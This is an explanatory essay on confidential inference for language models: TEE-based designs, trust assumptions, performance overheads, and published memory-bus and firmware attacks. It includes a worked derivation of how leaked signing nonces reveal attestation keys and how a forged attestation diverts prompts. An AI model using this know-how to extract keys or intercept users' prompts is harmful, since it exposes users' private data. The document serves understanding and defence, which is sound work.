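*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, describes a design for a service with three parties: a user with a private prompt, a company that owns the model, and a cloud provider that owns the machines. In the full version of the design, the provider can't read the prompt or the model's weights, and the user doesn't have to take the model owner's word that nobody else can read the prompt.

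Before any user connects, the model owner encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage, and a key management service (KMS) holds the decryption key. Developers also build the program that will run inside the TEE and compute its measurement, a set of hashes that changes if anyone alters the program or the software it starts with. The KMS releases the key only to a TEE with an approved measurement.

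1. The provider's software starts the program inside a TEE. The program generates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
2. The hardware measures the program and signs an attestation document that contains the measurement and the temporary public key.
3. The KMS checks the signature and the measurement, encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, and sends it back. The program decrypts the key and then the weights.
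4. The user's client checks an attestation document in the same way and encrypts the prompt so that only the program in the TEE can decrypt it.
5. The provider's software passes the encrypted prompt into the TEE through a single channel.
6. The program decrypts the prompt, has the accelerator run the model, and encrypts the answer for the client.

The signed document must include the public key. Otherwise, the provider could pass on a genuine signature with its own public key, read the prompt, and re-encrypt it for the TEE.

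A service can also use a TEE and still expose every prompt to the provider. In a simpler version of the design, the client's encryption ends at the provider's front end, which forwards the plain text to the TEE. This protects the weights from the provider but leaves the prompts visible to it. To find out whether a "confidential" service hides prompts from the provider, users can therefore ask where the prompts are decrypted.

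### Whom the user still has to trust

Users have to trust the chip maker, because every check relies on its signature. If someone steals the signing key, or the chip measures programs incorrectly, an attestation document proves nothing. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, whose blockchain uses TEEs, suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of the processors they sell. A government could then order them to hand the keys over. The author admits this is speculative.

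The user also has to trust the program's authors. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's TEE technology, points out that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. A program that copies every prompt to a log file has a valid measurement, and so does a copy of vLLM with a pickle flaw. An intruder who exploits the flaw after launch runs code inside the TEE, where the prompts are in plain text, without changing the attestation document.

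Someone also has to approve the measurement, since a user can't tell from a hash what a program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the developers publish the source code and use a reproducible build, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same program. The user, or an auditor the user trusts, can compile it and compare its hash with the measurement. If only the model owner can build the program, the user has to trust that the owner added nothing to it. Auditors should also check the compiler and third-party libraries, because malicious code in either would end up inside the TEE.

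The measurement has to cover everything that can influence the program, and on commercial clouds it often doesn't. According to the Ritual employee's post, Google publishes the start-up firmware for its protected virtual machines but not the source code, and outsiders can't reproduce the build. The host also supplies tables that describe the hardware, and these can contain small programs that the protected system runs with full access to its memory. Google publishes no signed reference values for the tables. The security company Edgeless Systems reproduced an attack that uses such tables, called BadAML, on a server with AMD's protection.

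Anyone who can edit the KMS's policy can give themselves permission to decrypt the weights, including a thief who takes over the model owner's administrator account at the cloud provider. The same edit exposes prompts if clients encrypt them through the KMS. A KMS that runs inside a TEE reduces this risk but is harder to build. Administrators also have to withdraw approval from old versions of the program, or an attacker could start one with a known flaw and the KMS would give it the key.

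### Accelerators with and without their own protection

A TEE on the CPU doesn't automatically cover the GPU, which is a separate device with its own memory. Some accelerators have their own protection. They decrypt data themselves, switch off debugging functions that could expose it, and sign their own attestation documents. In the strictest version, only the accelerator has the keys, and the CPU forwards encrypted data. Otherwise, a program on the CPU handles the unencrypted data before encrypting it again for the GPU, so the CPU needs a TEE too. NVIDIA's H100 requires a TEE on the CPU, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) explains. The client should then check attestation documents from both chips.

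An operator can also attach an accelerator without these features to a protected processor. Either the hardware restricts the connection to the TEE, or the operator treats the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach isn't completely secure, because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. The client also has no direct proof that the accelerator's debugging functions are off, because the accelerator provides no attestation document.

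Keeping only part of the model in a TEE is another way to use ordinary GPUs. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) runs the embedding layer in a TEE on the user's machine and everything else on a normal server. The server could recover the user's words by looking up their embeddings, so the method first replaces rare words, and some common ones, with similar words. A user who asks about a rare disease might therefore get an answer about a different one. The method increased inference time by 29% on Llama 2 7B and 38% on Llama 3 8B, mostly because of the TEE's encryption. Replacing the words accounted for less than 1%. On a test of sentiment in film reviews, the replacements cut the accuracy of BERT, an older language model, from 90.5% to between 82.7% and 84.5%.

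### Extending the protection to several machines

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device and leave the links between accelerators out of their design. In the four-worker example, an attacker could reconstruct the prompt from the activations that any worker receives, so one worker without a trusted execution environment (TEE) exposes the whole conversation.

Workers therefore have to authenticate each other. Worker 1 could check Worker 2's attestation document before sending it anything, and Worker 2 could do the same with Worker 3. In a service with many machines, a KMS could instead check each worker once and issue it a certificate for mutual TLS, provided the matching private key never leaves the TEE. Worker 4 would then accept connections only from machines that had started the approved program. An intruder who broke into the host operating system of Worker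 3 couldn't steal its private key, as he could from an ordinary server. Workers should check in both directions, because a worker outside the boundary could also send altered activations.

Data that leaves a TEE's memory loses the hardware's protection. *AMD SEV-SNP* treats networks and storage as untrusted and relies on software such as TLS and disk encryption to protect data there. A KV cache in a shared store also needs software encryption, and the keys must stay inside the TEE.

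Connections between GPUs are harder, because they carry much more data. NVIDIA's chips differ considerably here:

| NVIDIA system | Memory on the GPU | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | not encrypted | NVLink unprotected, so protected data has to go through the CPU |
| B200 (Blackwell) | encrypted | NVLink encrypted between the GPUs of one server |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | – | NVLink encrypted across a rack of 72 GPUs |

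NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. The H100 entries come from Chrapek and colleagues, who also say that the Blackwell generation encrypts GPU memory. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the encrypted NVLink on a server with eight B200s.

The Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA lists as in full production, joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment (TEE), and StorageReview reports that it encrypts every bus between the chips. NVIDIA's new Vera CPU supports confidential computing, which its earlier Grace CPU did not. These descriptions come from NVIDIA or repeat its announcement, so they show what the rack is designed to protect, not how well it would withstand an attack.

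Protecting a whole rack matters because most models would fit inside it. Each Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory, so 72 of them have about 20.7 TB. That is enough for several trillion 16-bit weights and many KV caches, so an operator wouldn't have to send activations outside the rack. But disaggregated serving and shared cache stores may still span several racks, which communicate over InfiniBand or Ethernet, and the operator has to make sure this traffic is encrypted too.

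Network transfers could be slow on H100s. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB/s between confidential GPU servers, compared with 40 GB/s without protection, because the GPUs can't send data directly over the network. They conclude that splitting a model between such servers is inefficient. For a single request in the four-worker example, the limit would hardly matter. The prompt's 164 MB of activations would take 55 ms per link instead of 4 ms, and each new token about 5 microseconds. The limit matters more for disaggregated serving, where moving the full 3.3 GB cache would take 1.1 seconds instead of 0.08, and for servers that handle many requests at once. The connection also needs its own encryption, and Chrapek and colleagues mention an overhead of up to 90% for IPsec, a standard way to encrypt network traffic.

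### What protected inference costs

Chrapek and colleagues measured Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on Intel servers with two processors each. Intel offers two kinds of TEE. SGX protects a single program, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. TDX is easier to use, but the user has to trust more code.

In the main single-processor tests, with 1,024-token prompts and 128-token answers, SGX slowed inference by 4.8% to 6.2% and TDX by 5.5% to 10.7%. The tests used a batch of six requests to measure throughput and single requests to measure the delay per token. Running in a virtual machine without any protection slowed inference by 1.8% to 5.4%, which accounted for up to about half of TDX's slowdown.

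The overhead grew sharply when a model had to use both processors, with TDX running 12% to 24% slower than an unprotected server. The processors encrypt all data they send each other, and instructions about which processor's memory should hold which data had no effect under TDX. SGX was even worse in this respect, with overheads of up to 230%. The 70-billion-weight model needed both processors, and under TDX it took more than 200 ms per token, which is slower than most people read.

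Larger batches usually reduced the overhead, because the processor does more arithmetic for each piece of data it decrypts. For 16-bit weights, TDX's throughput overhead fell from 7–10% to 4–7% at a batch size of about 512. Longer prompts also reduced the overhead, up to 2,048 tokens. Beyond that, it rose again because the growing KV cache no longer fitted well into the processor's fast on-chip memory.

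On a rented H100, Chrapek and colleagues tested only the 7-billion-weight model. With protection on, the GPU was 7.5% slower for small batches and short prompts and 4.4% slower for large ones. The H100 doesn't encrypt its GPU memory, so these figures exclude any slowdown from doing so. For small batches, the protected GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a protected CPU. At a batch size of 128, the costs were about equal.

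Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, on several B200 GPUs with and without protection. Their results are better than one would expect from the CPU figures.

| Hardware | Model | Conditions | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Xeon, SGX | Llama 2 | batches of 1 and 6 | 4.8–6.2% |
| One Xeon, TDX | Llama 2 | batches of 1 and 6 | 5.5–10.7% |
| Two Xeons, TDX | Llama 2 | model spread over both | 12–24% |
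| One H100 | Llama 2 7B | various batch sizes and prompt lengths | 4.4–7.5% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | mostly decoding | about 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | mostly decoding | 2.8–3.6% |
| One B200, poorly configured | Qwen3-8B | commands sent one at a time | 35–39% |

The poorly configured system is slow because the protection makes it wait at every step for the new token to be copied back to the CPU, and the serving program can't prepare the next step while it waits. Commands to the GPU also travel over an encrypted channel, which raised the time to send each one from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a simulated decoding step with 181 commands, the total time rose from 2.6 to 6.4 ms, and slower sending accounts for about 2.2 ms of that 3.8 ms increase. When the CPU sent the whole step as one prepared package (a CUDA graph), protection added only 0.09 ms.

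The remaining slowdown comes mainly from encrypted traffic between GPUs. Prefill slows most because the GPUs must exchange data for the whole prompt before continuing, while decoding already spends much of its time waiting for memory. A service that reads long documents and gives short answers will therefore slow down more than a chatbot that writes long replies. Using fewer GPUs also reduces the slowdown. In this test, four protected B200s delivered 94% of the throughput of eight.

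Moving caches out of the GPU is separately limited by the encrypted connection to the CPU, which reached about 10 GB/s because only one CPU core can encrypt for each GPU. At that speed, saving the 3.3 GB example cache to main memory takes about a third of a second.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so an independent replication would be useful. But they compared the same machine with protection on and off, and they also published the unfavourable results. They measured only one server, without transfers between machines, and didn't test whether the protection could withstand an attack.

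### Reading keys from the memory bus

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) prices the interposers in the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000. The attackers also controlled the server's software, as a dishonest machine owner would.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. The result depends only on the key, the address and the data:

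ciphertext = E(key, address, data).

Writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who watches the connection can't decrypt the ciphertext, but can record the ciphertexts of known values at that address and recognise them later. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the server version dropped this protection to cover up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

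Repeated ciphertexts were enough for Chuang and colleagues to steal the key behind Intel's attestation. To sign a document, the processor picks a secret random number k and uses it a few bits at a time. Each group of bits selects an entry from a table in memory. The attacker first records the ciphertext of every entry, then watches which one the program picks. If a group has four bits, 64 such observations reveal all 256 bits of k. A signature of this type satisfies

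s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n,

where d is the private key and everything except k and d is public. Anyone who knows k can solve for the private key:

d = (s·k − z)·r⁻¹ mod n.

One signature is enough. The machine they attacked had Intel's highest trust rating, so a client had no reason to doubt it.

An attacker who has the key doesn't need to break into a working TEE. In step 2 of the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, he can sign a document that contains the approved measurement and his own public key. The user's client finds a valid signature, encrypts the prompt with the attacker's public key, and sends it to him. He can then run the model on an ordinary GPU and return a normal answer. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this kind of deception on an application that serves a language model. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting an attestation document from a GPU in a different computer.

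Battering RAM changes memory traffic instead of only watching it. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the processor's checks. After someone flips a switch, it redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to its developers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The attacker can then damage encrypted data or replace it with an old version. According to Intel, this gave the researchers read and write access to any SGX-protected memory.

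| Attack | Access and equipment | Systems | What the attacker gets | Forged attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | physical access, under $1,000, under 45 minutes | SGX with DDR4 memory | an SGX signing key | yes |
| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | physical access, about $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | read and write access to SGX memory | possible on SGX, since Intel says its attestation keys are exposed |
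| TEE.fail, October 2025 | physical access, under $1,000, about 15 minutes | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Intel's attestation key, and signing keys from a program on AMD | yes, for SGX and TDX |
| BadFuse, May 2026 | software only | AMD EPYC Milan | the seed behind the attestation keys | probably possible with the seed |

DDR5 is the generation of memory after DDR4, and TEE.fail showed that the newer servers that use it are vulnerable too. The times for WireTap and TEE.fail come from the Ritual employee's post.

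The BadFuse attack shows that an attacker doesn't always need physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a flaw in how AMD's security processor decrypts its firmware, which lets an attacker run code on that processor. BadFuse then reads the secret seed stored in the chip. The processor derives its attestation keys from this seed, so an attacker who has it could probably sign a false statement that the machine runs the latest, repaired firmware.

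### What Intel and AMD replied

Intel says that its memory encryption was never meant to stop physical attacks and that it doesn't plan to issue CVE numbers for WireTap or Battering RAM. An optional integrity check on newer Xeon processors helps against attacks that redirect memory addresses, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who only watches memory traffic. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption with an update, so the affected processors will stay vulnerable.

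AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no fix. However, AMD released updates for another flaw that requires physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considered that flaw out of scope.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) finds this unconvincing, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat TEEs are supposed to address. The manufacturers did exclude physical attacks in their technical documents, so they can fairly say they never promised to protect against them. But companies market TEEs as a way to use a machine without trusting its operator, who always has physical access to it.

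### Why it matters who owns the machine

In a large cloud provider's data centre, an attacker would have to get an interposer past guards, biometric locks and cameras and install it in the right server. Several people would probably notice. A business that rents protected machines there is still well protected against other customers, intruders in the provider's software, and a single dishonest administrator. It is less protected against the provider as a company or a government that can give the provider orders.

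In an open network, the attacker may own the server and keep it at home. He can take days to install an interposer unobserved, and he needs to extract an attestation key only once. The attestation document identifies the chip and the software but not the building, so a client can't use it to tell whether the server is in a guarded data centre or someone's garage.

The Phala network relies on TEEs. Its software, dstack, lets developers run applications inside TDX on machines from various hosting companies. The language-model application that Chuang and colleagues broke used dstack, and they say their attack defeats TDX's protection for every application that relies on it. The WireTap researchers had already demonstrated their attack on four networks, including Phala. They advised such networks to restrict who can join as a trusted node.

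The networks seem to have followed this advice. According to the Ritual employee's post, every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began doing so afterwards. Strangers can still supply hardware to some of them, but a valid attestation document is no longer enough to join.

Splitting a model among several owners makes the problem worse. Suppose each of four workers has an independent 5% chance of belonging to someone who has extracted its keys. Any one of them can reconstruct the prompt, so the chance of exposure is

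1 − (1 − 0.05)⁴ ≈ 18.5%.

Extra machines help with correctness, because one honest machine can reveal another's wrong answer, but each one is another place where someone could read the prompt.

Networks are now trying to establish where a server is and who controls it. In Proof of Cloud, a joint project that includes Phala, people visit a provider and confirm that it controls a particular machine. Intel has specified a Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement from a hosting company that it controls a given processor. The tools for it weren't available when the Ritual employee wrote the post, and AMD had announced nothing comparable. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines. With any of these methods, the user has to trust both the chip's maker and the organisation that vouches for the server.
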